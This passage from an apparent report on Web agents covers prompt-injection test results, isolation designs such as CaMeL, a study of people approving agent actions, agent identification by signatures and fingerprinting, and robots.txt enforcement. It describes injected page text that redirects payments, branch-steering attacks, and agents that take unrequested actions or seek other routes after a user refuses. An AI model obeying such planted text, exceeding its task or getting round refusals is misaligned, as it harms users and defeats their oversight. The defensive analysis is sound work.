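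In browser use, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded across 129 scenarios. This is a strong result, but if the scenarios were independent trials, the true attack success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Attackers also look for methods the test didn't cover. PYMNTS reports a 1% attack success rate for an earlier version of Claude's browser extension, against an attacker that adapted and combined known techniques, and treats even that as a meaningful risk.

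*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports results that OpenAI published on 7 October. The model scored 99.99% against direct injection but 97.13% against indirect injection, which arrives through outside content such as Web pages. Roughly one indirect attack in 35 therefore worked. This gap matters for Web agents because they spend most of their time reading what strangers have written. A single percentage does not show how the attack success rate would rise with repeated attempts, so it cannot be ranked against Gray Swan's figures. Parker explains that Google tracks attack success rates for Chrome to guide its engineering, but gives no numbers.

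### Keeping page text away from the choice of action

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, limits what an agent can do without relying on the model to resist untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL divides the work between two language models, a planner and a reader. The planner receives the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program before the agent reads any untrusted content. The reader extracts facts from pages and messages but has no tools and cannot send instructions to the planner. An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out the plan and labels each value with its source and who may see it. Before each tool call, rules written in code check the tool, the values and their labels, then allow or refuse the call.

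Suppose the hotel's page contains a false notice telling booking agents to send the deposit to a different account. In an ordinary agent, the notice reaches the model that selects the next step, and the model may obey it. Under CaMeL, the planner has already written something like this:

```
offer = extract(hotel_page, [price, account])
if flight_price + offer.price <= 900:
    ask_user(offer)
    pay(offer.account, offer.price)
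```

The notice can only affect the values that the reader extracts. It cannot add a step, skip the question to the user or send the agent to another site. The false account number might still end up in `offer.account`. To guard against this, the labels let a rule refuse any payment to an account whose number came from an untrusted page. The agent then has to get the number from a source the operator trusts, such as a register of merchants.

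Nikolaou and colleagues write one such rule as

AG(send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted)).

AG means "at every point on every possible path", and a tainted value is one that comes from an untrusted source. Under this rule, the agent may never send money if untrusted content determined the recipient or the amount. This is too strict for booking a trip, because the price of a hotel room always comes from the hotel. An operator would have to relax the rule for amounts, perhaps by asking the user, and the protection would then depend partly on the user's attention.

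The plan also solves the budget problem. The interpreter adds $520 and $430, gets $950 and never reaches the payment. But this works only if the planner included the check. CaMeL's rules look at one tool call at a time, so they don't naturally express a requirement about the whole task. *CaMeLoT* adds a stage that examines the finished plan before anything runs. It can establish, for example, that every path to a payment first passes through the user's approval. If one does not, the checker returns that path and the planner tries to repair the plan. The method simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects safe plans.

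CaMeL protects the choice of actions and, through its rules, some of the values those actions use, but it cannot ensure that a page's content is true. A false statement can therefore do harm without changing any of the agent's steps. If a page describes a noisy hotel as quiet, the model that reads the page will pass that on, and the agent may book the room.

Its security also reduces flexibility. The agent cannot plan how to carry out a request such as "do whatever the hotel's check-in email asks" until it has read the email. Microsoft's FIDES, a related design, plans one step at a time while hiding untrusted content from the planner. However, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) finds that FIDES has the same basic difficulty with tasks whose steps are set out in untrusted data.

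Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking, which is how most agents use ordinary websites. Their planner has to write a branch in advance for each thing that might happen, including cookie notices and failed clicks. In an earlier test with well-defined tools, plans averaged about 5 tool calls and 4 branches. Plans for screen tasks averaged 41 calls and 40 branches, and roughly half of each plan went unused in any run.

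On OSWorld, a set of realistic computer tasks, this design kept at most 57% of the performance that frontier models reach without the isolation. Smaller open-source models improved by up to 19%, which suggests the imposed structure helped them. The researchers count a task as solved if at least one of a set number of attempts succeeds. They call this an upper bound, since in practice somebody would have to pick out the successful attempt.

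Part of CaMeL's protection is also hard to transfer to agents that work by clicking on a screen. A rule can govern a tool called "send money", but a click at a certain point on the screen might pay a bill or close a window. Foerster and colleagues left such rules out. They also identified a remaining weakness called branch steering, in which misleading content on a page leads the agent down a branch that the plan permits but the user would not have wanted. Their countermeasures compare several views of the same page, which makes these attacks less likely to succeed but does not rule them out.

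Chrome's critic borrows from this research, but Chrome's planner still reads page content. This keeps the agent adaptable but gives up the guarantee that pages cannot choose actions. The remaining protection is the critic, a second model that is harder to mislead because it sees less. CaMeL has a practical advantage for an operator that buys its model from someone else. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL treats the model as a black box, so nobody has to retrain it.

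### Whether people read what they approve

Many of these designs end with a question to the user, so their value depends on how carefully people answer. Yan tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the tasks required, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

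The 34 participants who had to approve every action let through 40% of the unrequested ones (96 of 238). They spent about eight seconds on each decision. Some approvals may have been deliberate, since 30 of the 34 accepted a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, participants approved 32% of the unrequested actions. Twelve people allowed the assistant to read private messages, and 11 bought the lounge pass.

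Asking people less often did not make them more careful. In a second group, a model approved eight harmless actions by itself and asked the user about ten, including all seven unrequested ones. Participants approved 46% of those seven. A third group wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Their rules and answers together blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the group that decided on every action individually.

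Nobody in the study risked their own money or data, so people may be more careful with a real card. But the simulated day contained only 18 actions, and fatigue could build up over weeks of use, as evidence from software developers suggests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that practitioners became less careful over time, clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped the review when they were in a hurry. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files and found problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the agent's actions went through automatically, often because users had turned off the requests to avoid answering hundreds in a session. In 31 cases the request showed a command without explaining its effect on the files.

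Le Hegaret's paper likewise calls for real consent before consequential actions, but warns that people who must click "OK" at every step will eventually do so blindly. Better wording may help somewhat. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing whether an action can be undone. For the hotel, a useful request would state that the room is non-refundable and that the trip now costs $950. Better wording would help less with another problem the study describes, that agents look for alternative routes after a refusal. A user who rejects one hotel payment may soon face a request for a slightly different one.

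### What the airline can know

The airline usually can't tell whether an agent has any of the controls described in this section, because an agent without them can send the same booking request. The airline's server receives that request and a valid login, and neither shows whether a critic reviewed the action or the user approved the fare.

An operator can publish a description of its safeguards, as Google has done, but the airline cannot tell from a request whether they were switched on. Chrome also updates automatically, so the safeguards may have changed since the description was published. Cornelißen advises sites to add their own clearly labelled confirmation step for purchases and bookings, with a receipt and a way to cancel. This makes it easier for a careful agent to stop at the right moment, but it does not prove that a person was present, since an agent that can fill in the booking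 form can also press "Confirm".

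## How a site can tell which agent is calling

The airline cannot see an agent's internal controls, but it can try to identify who operates it. If it recognises an operator's agents across visits, it can limit how often they search for fares, give them access that unknown agents do not get, or complain to the right company. Sites have long relied on two clues, the name a program gives and the network address it connects from.

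### Declared names and network addresses

A Web request usually includes a User-Agent string, a short text naming the software that sent it. Nobody checks this text, so any program can copy another's. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, also point out that an agent running in Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, may need to identify itself as Chromium for pages to display properly. Its string then looks the same as that of a person using the browser.

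Network addresses are harder to fake because the caller has to receive the server's reply at the address it gives. Some operators publish lists of the addresses their agents use, and sites let those addresses in. But many operators rent their computers from cloud companies. The cloud company publishes an address as its own, the operator publishes it again, and little connects the address to its current renter. When the operator stops using the address, sites that still trust it will let in whoever rents it next. Operators can buy their own blocks of addresses, but this is expensive, takes specialist knowledge and may bring a previous owner's bad reputation. Address lists don't help identify an agent in the user's own browser, because it connects from the user's home.

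An operator could also agree on a password with each site. This works between business partners, but an agent that might visit any site on the Web cannot arrange passwords with all of them.

### How an agent signs a request

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the Internet's technical standards, has a working group on a replacement called Web Bot Auth. It relies on pairs of cryptographic keys. The operator signs requests with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key. Under the draft by Meunier, who works at Cloudflare, and Major, who works at Google, a signed visit to the airline would go like this:

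1. The operator publishes its public keys in a file, called a directory, at a fixed place on its own website.
2. For each request, the agent's software signs the name of the airline's site and the address of the operator's directory, together with the times at which the signature was made and will expire.
3. The airline's server, or an intermediary in front of it, reads the directory's address from the request and fetches the keys. It stores a copy for later requests.
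4. The server picks out the right key and checks the signature.
5. If the signature is valid, the server records the directory's address as the agent's identifier. The airline can then log, slow down, admit or block that identifier, much as it used to do with network addresses.

A shortened request for a page of fares, adapted from the draft's own example, looks like this:

```
GET /fares/singapore HTTP/1.1
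Host: airline.example
Signature-Agent: trip="https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: trip=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="trip");
    created=1796464800; expires=1796468400;
    keyid="x5Tq..."; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: trip=:Rk9v...:
```

- The first two lines are those of any Web request and give the page and the site.
- `Signature-Agent` gives the website where the operator publishes its keys. The label `trip` ties this line to the two signature lines below it.
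- `Signature-Input` lists what the signature covers. `@authority` stands for the site's name, here `airline.example`. The entry after it covers the operator's address, so nobody can replace that address without making the signature invalid.
- `created` and `expires` count seconds from the start of 1970. This signature lasts 3,600 seconds, or one hour.
- `keyid` is a short code computed from the public key, which tells the server which key in the directory to use.
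- `tag` marks the signature as belonging to Web Bot Auth, so that the server can ignore signatures made for other purposes.
- `Signature` contains the signature itself, shortened here to a few letters.

Because the identifier is an address, sites can still recognize the operator after it changes its keys. The operator publishes the new key next to the old one and removes the old one later.

Servers have to store each key with the address it belongs to. Otherwise, an impostor could get its own key accepted under its own address, then sign a request with that key that names a reputable operator's address. The server would find the key in its store and attribute the request to the reputable operator. The operator would never find out, because nobody would have fetched its directory.

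When the server cannot reach the directory, Meunier and Major advise sites to treat the request as unverified rather than invalid, since the operator's website may be down.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone who holds a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the request. According to the draft, it does not establish who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmful or whether anyone authorised the request.

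On the trip to Singapore, a signature would let the airline recognise the operator it dealt with yesterday. If the directory is on a well-known company's website, the airline could also infer that the company is the operator, because only someone in control of the website could have put the keys there. But the airline would not learn which user sent the agent or whether that user wanted this flight. The agent's signatures would still be valid if a hotel review had misled it. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) compares this to knowing who is knocking without knowing whether to open the door. Cloudflare has similarly argued, about bot detection in general, that sites need to know about behaviour and intent because they want some bots and don't want some human visitors.

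The standard will also cover only part of the trip. The working group's charter, published in the IETF's *WG Action* (2025), limits the group's work to sites that mainly serve people. It excludes programming interfaces and connections between agents, which rules out the agent's direct call to the booking service and its exchanges with the hotel's agent.

A valid signature does not prove that the operator's agent sent the request it is attached to. The signature above covers the airline's name but not the page or the content, so anyone who obtains it can attach it to a request for a different page on the same site, and it will pass the check until it expires. Encryption hides requests from most outsiders, but intermediaries handle them in readable form, and copies may end up in logs. Someone who reused the signature on the booking page would still need the user's login to buy a ticket, but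 they could flood the airline with searches in the operator's name and get the operator blocked.

An operator can reduce this risk by also signing the page's path, the search terms and the type of request. Signing the content of a form takes an extra step, which the draft leaves optional because most automated requests only read pages. Giving signatures a short lifetime also helps. The draft recommends at most 24 hours, while Rijo reports that Cloudflare suggests about a minute because Cloudflare does not check whether a signature has been used before. A site can make that check by asking for a one-time number in each signature and refusing any number it has already seen, but all of its servers then need to share an up-to-date record of those numbers.

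The draft has no way to revoke a stolen key. The operator can only delete the key from its directory, and each server will keep accepting it until that server refreshes its copy of the directory. The draft's sample directory allows servers to keep a copy for a day.

Finally, an operator can change its identity. If the airline blocks its address, the operator can publish new keys at a new address and return unrecognised. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for honest operators that want sites to recognise them.

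Blocking signed identities is a weak defence against a determined operator, which can change its address. Signatures work better when recognised operators get a benefit, such as permission to search more often, because an operator that changes its address then loses that benefit. But this also puts new operators at a disadvantage, since they have no record.

### Who signs so far

Companies began using Web Bot Auth when it was still far from being a standard. Cloudflare proposed it in May 2025 and started accepting signatures as proof of identity that July. The working group was meant to finish its specification by April 2026, but didn't adopt the draft by Meunier and Major until 1 September. The draft is still a working document and will expire on 5 March 2027 unless a newer version replaces it.

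OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests, according to Rijo's survey of signers. Google signs some of its agent's requests, but it calls the feature experimental and advises sites to keep relying mainly on address checks. Amazon's AgentCore, a service on which other companies run their agents, signs browser traffic with one key for the whole service, so a site can tell that an agent runs on AgentCore but not which company it belongs to. Amazon plans separate keys for customers.

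Meta's Muse agent did not sign its requests when it came out. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Jérôme Segura, a researcher at DataDome, observed Meta signing some requests from Muse and from one of its crawlers, starting around 12 October. Meta had not announced the change, and at the end of October its public documentation still described only address checks. Segura gave no percentage, but called the number of signed requests relatively small and said sites still needed other ways to detect the rest. The unsigned requests matter because Muse is the busiest agent in HUMAN's data.

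Agents that run on the user's computer are another gap. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) names four agents that do not take part in Web Bot Auth, all of which ran locally in the study: Atlas, Comet, Browser Use and Skyvern. One possible reason is that an operator can guard a private key on its own servers, but a key inside software on millions of home computers would soon leak. Giving each user a separate key would avoid the leak but let sites track the person, which is why Meunier and Major warn against tying keys to individuals.

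Arkose Labs found that most legitimate agents still arrive without proof of who runs them. Meunier and Major insist that a missing signature is not evidence of anything, because the sender may be a person, an agent that has never adopted the signing protocol, or an agent that is hiding its identity.

### Recognising agents that do not sign

A site can also guess what is visiting from the traces the visitor leaves, a method called fingerprinting. Two studies from 2026 tested how well it works on Web agents.

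For FP-Agent, Wang and colleagues built a website with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum. They ran seven agents about 1,000 times each and asked 56 students to do each task three times. The site recorded 418 features of the visitor's browser, such as screen size and fonts, and 50 features of how the visitor typed, scrolled and used the mouse. The researchers then trained a classifier, a program that sorts visits by type, on 80% of the visits and tested it on the rest.

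The classifier's F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and drops when the classifier misses visits of a given type or mislabels other visits as that type. Using browser features alone, the classifier scored about 0.8, largely because three of the agents could look identical. It scored above 0.99 using behaviour alone and 1 using both.

Those scores are for new visits in which both the agent and the task were already in the training data. When Wang and colleagues held one task back from training, the classifier scored between 0.63 and 0.80 using behaviour alone, with the lowest score on flight booking. Adding browser features brought the scores back up to between 0.93 and 0.97. The classifier can identify only the seven agents it was trained on.

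Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, looked at network traces as well. They ran six agents 30 times each through seven test pages, and compared them with 30 people and three conventional crawlers. They examined four kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What the site records | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The intervals between requests | 85.7% |
| Connection set-up | How the visitor's software opens an encrypted connection | 76.7% |
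| Request headers | The descriptive lines sent with each request | 82.0% |
| Behaviour on the page | Typing, scrolling, clicks and mouse movement | 100% |

The agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had nearly identical connections and headers, so the classifier needed timing or behaviour to tell them apart reliably. The 100% figure excludes the crawlers, which do not run the script that records behaviour.

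Parts of this design probably made the task easier than it would be on a real site. Four of the six agents skipped the last test page in every run, and the list of pages visited was one of the behavioural features. All 30 people used the researchers' laptop, which protected their privacy but meant the classifier could partly have learned to recognise that computer. When Kang and colleagues removed the features most likely to reveal a particular machine or network, the score for recognising people from their connections fell from 0.97 to 0.84, but the score for all the evidence combined stayed perfect.

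Neither study shows how often a working system would mistake people for agents. FP-Agent's test set contained roughly 109 human visits, and the combined classifier labeled all of them correctly. Even if those visits were independent, the true error rate could be as high as 2.7%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a site that received 10,000 visits, 100 of them from agents, would wrongly flag about 270 human visits, far more than the number of agent visits.

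Recognising an agent also takes time. In the study by Kang and colleagues, the classifier's F1 score passed 0.6 after three requests and improved with more behavioural data. FP-Agent's combined score levelled off after about a minute. On the Singapore trip, the agent might have collected all the fares it needed by then. Fingerprinting is therefore better for protecting a login or a payment, which comes late in a visit, than for keeping agents off public pages.

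Existing tools may do worse than either classifier. Wang and colleagues tested Cloudflare's free bot controls against seven agents. The controls fully blocked only Manus, which appears to declare itself, and the other six agents completed their tasks. The comparison favours FP-Agent, which had trained on those same seven agents, and it does not cover Cloudflare's paid products. Still, it suggests that the agents a small site can stop with free tools are mostly those that identify themselves.

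Both teams expect their classifiers to become less accurate as agents change, so a site would have to keep retraining them. A fingerprint also shows only that a visit resembles earlier ones. This may be enough to justify asking a visitor for a further check, but it is weak evidence in a complaint against a particular company.

### The dispute over privacy and gatekeeping

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a US digital-rights group, accepts that sites need protection from bots that overload them. But it objects that signatures would let sites block anyone they like, including competitors, dissidents and people who have not paid. Sites that admitted only approved bots could charge for approval, and researchers, archivists and start-ups that couldn't pay would lose access. EFF also mentions price-comparison services and tools for people with disabilities, which do much the same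 work as the trip agent.

Some of the engineers involved share this concern. At the group's November meeting, according to the minutes (IETF, 2025), several participants asked its leaders to define the problem before choosing a solution, and one expected the overall effect to be negative. In July, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) warned in *Anonymous Bot Authentication* that identifying each bot lets sites discriminate against particular bots, even when they act in the public interest. Their alternative would let a site separate wanted from unwanted traffic and limit how much each sender can do, without linking a request to a specific sender. The agenda for that month's IETF (2026) meeting allotted 40 minutes to each proposal.

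Anonymity makes it harder to hold someone responsible for what an agent does. If an agent made 50 false hotel bookings, the hotel might be able to use the agent's anonymous pass to cut it off, but not to identify who was responsible.

The main reply to these objections, in Meunier and Major's draft, is that operators choose whether to sign, and sites choose how to treat signed and unsigned requests. An operator needs only a website on which to publish its keys, not approval or an earlier relationship with the site. A website is cheaper than a block of network addresses, so signatures could be better for small operators than the address lists that sites use now. An IETF slide presentation adds a practical argument for identification, which is that systems that fight abuse look for automation and so treat agents as "guilty by association". Honest agents will therefore need some way to get different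 treatment.

This reply holds for the protocol, but less well for the services built on it. Cloudflare requires operators to register their key directories before it counts their traffic as verified. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* reserves the label "signed agent" for agents that also comply with the company's policy. Agent Community, a website critical of this arrangement, says that operators must apply and reach a minimum volume of traffic, and that Cloudflare removes those that become inactive. A volunteer's agent that checks a few archives each month might never qualify.

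These rules affect many sites because Cloudflare is so widely used. Surveys cited by Tech Policy Press in 2025 found that about 20% of all websites used Cloudflare, including more than 80% of those behind a reverse proxy, a server that receives a site's traffic first. In June 2026 Google, Shopify and several browser makers backed PACT, another Cloudflare protocol for trust in agents. *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare's AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative* (Montti, 2026) describes PACT as working on Cloudflare's own network. Under its charter, the working group must avoid "architectural bottlenecks" and address effects on the openness of the Web, but a standard for signatures cannot control which signers a private company trusts.

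The way a site identifies agents also affects users' privacy. A key that an operator uses for all its customers reveals little about any one of them, but sites want to know more. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that sites can now act against a single account behind a shared agent using a scrambled user number, called a Hashed User ID. Fingerprinting is more intrusive, because a site has to record how all its visitors type and move the mouse to find the agents among them. Kang and colleagues cite earlier research on more than 150,000 people, which found that users lost 78–85% of their anonymity within the first minute of a browsing session. Opposing signatures on privacy grounds could therefore reduce privacy if it led sites to watch everyone more closely.

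EFF worries more about what sites may do later than about what they do now. A shop that required signatures today would turn away nearly all the legitimate agents its customers send. Once the largest operators sign everything, a shop could require signatures and lose only the customers who use small operators' agents or run agents on their own computers. Small operators and people who run their own agents would then have to sign in practice.

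## How sites set and enforce rules for agents

A site that recognises an agent still has to decide what the agent may do and state that rule where the agent's software will check. Sites can state rules in several formats, but a request that breaks a rule will still succeed unless the site's own server or an intermediary refuses it.

### Ways of stating a rule

Sites have used robots.txt since 1994 to tell crawlers where they may go, and the IETF made it a formal standard, RFC 9309, in 2022. It is a text file at a fixed address on each site. The airline's file might contain:

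```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /account/
```

In the first group, the airline asks GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for training data, to stay off the whole site. In the second, it asks every other program to stay out of the account pages. The format can identify programs only by name and pages only by path. The airline couldn't use it to admit agents that buy tickets and exclude agents that copy fares for resale, because both read the same pages. An agent in the user's own browser often gives the browser's name, so a group written for that agent wouldn't match it.

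News sites mostly use robots.txt for outright bans. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026) found in *Is Misinformation More Open?* that 60% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of sites known for misinformation. When a reputable site named an AI crawler, it banned that crawler from every page 98.4% of the time. An agent that obeys robots.txt may therefore find unreliable news easier to access than reliable news.

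The other formats can express more, but they have the same weakness:

| Format | What a site can express | Can an agent read it? | Does anything enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Which named programs may fetch which paths | Yes | No, the agent operator decides whether to obey |
| IETF usage preferences | Yes or no to AI training, AI use and search | Yes, if its operator supports the draft format | No |
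| Content signals | Yes or no to search, AI input and AI training | Yes, if its operator supports them | No |
| Terms of service | Almost anything, in prose | Yes, but nobody can check how it understood them | The site, afterwards, by closing an account or suing |
| ODRL | Permissions, prohibitions and duties, with conditions | Yes, but reliably only with software built for it | Only a system built to apply it |

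The IETF's AI Preferences group wants sites to be able to state how a page may be used after a program fetches it. These "preferences" are the site's, not the user's. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) defines three categories. AI training means using content to change what a generative model has learned. AI use means giving content to such a model as input, unless the user provides it directly. Search means selecting pages and sending people to them. A site that writes `train-ai=n, search=y` disallows training, allows search, and leaves its preference on AI use unknown. If two statements conflict, the stricter one applies. A companion draft, *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026), describes how to attach these statements to pages through robots.txt and HTTP headers.

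The working group has not reached consensus on the categories, and they fit Web agents poorly. A "no" to AI use would cover both an agent that reads a fare to buy the ticket and a chatbot that summarises an article so that nobody visits the publisher. An airline couldn't signal that it welcomes the first but objects to the second. Cloudflare's content signals, which sites can already add to robots.txt, use nearly the same three categories and have the same problem.

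Operators have moved faster on training. On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a robots.txt group, beginning `User-Agent: __usage_ai-training`, that lets a site opt out of AI training by every participating company at once. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that Microsoft will honour it from February 2027 and Google from early 2027, while OpenAI has promised only "the coming months". Anthropic has begun to recognise it. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* that Meta has not committed to it. The draft does not address pages that an agent fetches while carrying out a task, so it would not affect the trip to Singapore.

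Sites can forbid almost anything in their terms of service, such as holding two refundable rooms for the same night, but courts decide whether breaking those terms is unlawful.

The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), a W3C standard since 2018, can turn some of these terms into data. Each rule in an ODRL policy permits, forbids or requires an action, and can carry conditions. A shortened policy for the airline's fares might look like this:

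```
{
  "permission": [{
    "target": "https://airline.example/fares",
    "action": "read",
    "constraint": [{ "leftOperand": "count",
                     "operator": "lteq",
                     "rightOperand": 50 }]
  }],
  "prohibition": [{
    "target": "https://airline.example/fares",
    "action": "sell"
  }]
}
```

The first rule permits up to 50 reads, and the second forbids reselling the fares. The airline's server could apply the first by counting each agent's requests, but it can't detect a resale, which happens elsewhere. ODRL defines what a policy means and leaves each system to apply it. Organisations in news syndication and industrial data-sharing networks have adopted versions of ODRL. This approach can work there because the parties already have contracts and compatible software. An agent that opens an unfamiliar hotel's page has neither. The instructions that OpenAI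 and Anthropic publish for site owners rely on robots.txt and do not mention ODRL.

### Whether robots.txt applies when a user wants the page

Robots.txt was written for crawlers, which follow links on their own. Operators disagree about whether it also applies when software fetches a page at a user's request.

OpenAI applies robots.txt to GPTBot and to its search crawler. For ChatGPT-User, which opens pages in response to users' questions, it says the rules "may not apply" because a user started the action. Its earlier documentation applied robots.txt to all three programs, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. Perplexity gives the same reason for generally ignoring the file with its Perplexity-User fetcher, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot*. Anthropic, by contrast,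 commits to not retrieving a site's pages for a user if the site disallows Claude-User. That commitment covers Anthropic's crawlers and fetchers, and separate instructions cover the browsers it hosts for agents.

OpenAI's position has some logic, since a browser does not check robots.txt before it opens a page for its user, and the W3C architecture note classes both browsers and agents as user agents. But a site may reasonably want to treat agents differently from browsers, because an agent may open 40 hotel pages where a person would open four, and nobody sees the advertisements that pay for those pages.

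The case for ignoring the file is strongest when the user supplies the address. It is weaker for the Singapore trip, where the user asked for a hotel and the agent chose which sites to read. The IETF group has not decided whether a page counts as "directly provided by the user" if the user only gives its address. If it does, a site's refusal of AI use would not cover a request to summarise that page, but it would still cover the hotel pages the agent found for itself.

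### How far operators obey

Kim and colleagues' 2025 study, *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives*, is the main earlier evidence on compliance. According to Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues, it found that AI bots showed moderate compliance and that some violations came from impostors using another bot's name. They also cite Liu and colleagues, who found that the major AI crawlers generally complied.

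Newer figures come from TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI firms. Search Engine Journal reports that in the first half of 2026, about 15% of the AI page-fetchers TollBit identified on European sites reached pages that robots.txt disallowed. ChatGPT-User reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the sites that named it in robots.txt. TollBit counts every such request as a bypass, regardless of the operator's stated policy. Since OpenAI does not promise that ChatGPT-User will obey robots.txt, the ChatGPT-User figure partly reflects disagreement about which requests the file should govern.

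The crawlers of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI evidently read robots.txt, though few of their requests are for it. The firm ScalePost tracked about a billion requests from these crawlers in 30 days, and Abu-Fadel reports that only 0.15% were for the file. The share can be this low because a crawler can read the file once and then fetch thousands of pages. It still averages roughly 1,000 reads a day for each of ScalePost's 50 or so publisher properties. The figure doesn't show whether the crawlers followed the file.

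### Blocking, challenges and charges

An intermediary can enforce a site's rules without the agent's cooperation. The simplest way is to block requests whose User-Agent string contains a listed name, usually with a 403 "Forbidden" error. This takes little work but is easy to evade, so stricter sites also require requests to come from a listed IP address or carry a valid signature.

Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers in July 2025 (Search Engine Roundtable, *Cloudflare To Block AI Crawlers By Default & Pay Per Crawl Model*, 2025). Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* (2026) announced separate settings for search, training and agents. Site owners can block each class everywhere, only on pages with advertisements, or nowhere. Cloudflare (2026) defines the agent class as anything automated that acts for a person in real time, including both chatbots that fetch a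 page and agents that operate a browser. A hotel that blocks this class to keep out chatbots will therefore also block agents trying to pay for a room.

Cloudflare had planned to block agents by default on new customers' advertising pages from 15 September 2026. Blaze Commerce's *What changed in Cloudflare on September 15, 2026*, an agency's guide for shop owners, reports that Cloudflare dropped the blocking defaults that day and instead added a setting against AI training. If that is right, each site still decides whether to refuse agents.

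A challenge is a page that blocks a visitor until their software runs a script or someone solves a puzzle. It tests whether the visitor looks like a person using an ordinary browser. An agent that drives a real browser may pass, as most did when Wang and colleagues tried Cloudflare's free controls. Anthropic promises that its crawlers will not try to get around such puzzles, so challenges may be most reliable against the best-behaved programs.

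An intermediary can also charge for access. It answers a request with the code 402, "Payment Required", and serves the page only if the operator agrees to pay. Cloudflare calls its version Pay Per Crawl. The intermediary has to know whom to bill, so charging depends on identification even more than blocking does. If 40 hotel pages for the trip each cost a cent, somebody also has to decide whether the 40 cents come out of the user's $900.

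### What sites serve to a declared agent

Site owners set these rules in an intermediary's control panel, where outsiders can't read them. The way to discover them is to visit as an agent and see what comes back. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, did this on a large scale with a system called Parallax. For each page it works as follows:

1. A program that imitates Chrome's way of connecting requests the page and calls itself Chrome.
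2. The same program requests the page again under a series of other identities, in random order and at least two seconds apart. They include ChatGPT-User, Googlebot, Firefox and an invented research bot. For almost all of them, only the User-Agent string changes.
3. The program visits as Chrome twice more, once at a random point in the series and once at the end.
4. Parallax records refusals and compares the text of the pages it received.

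The repeat visits are there because pages change by themselves, as headlines and advertisements rotate. If C₁ and C₂ are the first and last Chrome copies and A is the copy an agent's name received, the difference that counts is

Δ = min[δ(C₁, A), δ(C₂, A)] − δ(C₁, C₂).

Here δ runs from 0 for identical texts to 1 for texts that share no short sequences of words. The last term subtracts the page's natural change. A second measure counts added text. The Chrome visit in the middle is a control. Chen and colleagues set the thresholds so that this visit would look altered on no more than about 1% of sites, and it did on 0.9%. A simple text comparison flagged the same visit on 7.2% of sites, nearly as often as it flagged visits under the AI names, so it would have counted ordinary change as special treatment. Parallax found 97% of the changes planted on test pages.

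The main run took place in October 2026 and started from the 10,000 most popular domains. After removing those that did not serve Chrome an ordinary page and merging duplicates, Chen and colleagues had 4,705 sites. The program calling itself ChatGPT-User got the same page as Chrome on 74% of them, an altered page on 5% and a refusal on 21%. Some of the other names fared quite differently:

| Name given | Sites that refused | Sites that altered the page |
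|---|---|---|
| Firefox | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Invented research bot | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% | 4.6% |
| Googlebot | 21.6% | 5.3% |
| python-requests, a common programming tool | 23.1% | 2.6% |
| ClaudeBot, Anthropic's training crawler | 27.8% | 4.1% |

Between 18% and 28% of sites refused AI names, but sites refused other well-known automated names at similar rates. When sites refused AI names, they returned the code 403 in 82% of cases and asked for payment in 3.9%. Travel sites were the strictest group, refusing the three programs that fetch pages for users 37% of the time on average, although the sample contained only 83 travel sites. In a sample of less popular sites, ranked between 10,000 and one million, only 8–11% refused these programs, so the agent may have less trouble with a small hotel than with a large booking site.

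Two intermediaries, Cloudflare and Akamai, handled traffic for 49% of the popular sites and accounted for 75% of the refusals. Sites behind Akamai often refused any automated visitor, and 32% of them refused the invented bot. Only 0.9% of sites behind Cloudflare refused that bot, but 27% refused ChatGPT-User, which suggests a rule that targets AI bots by name.

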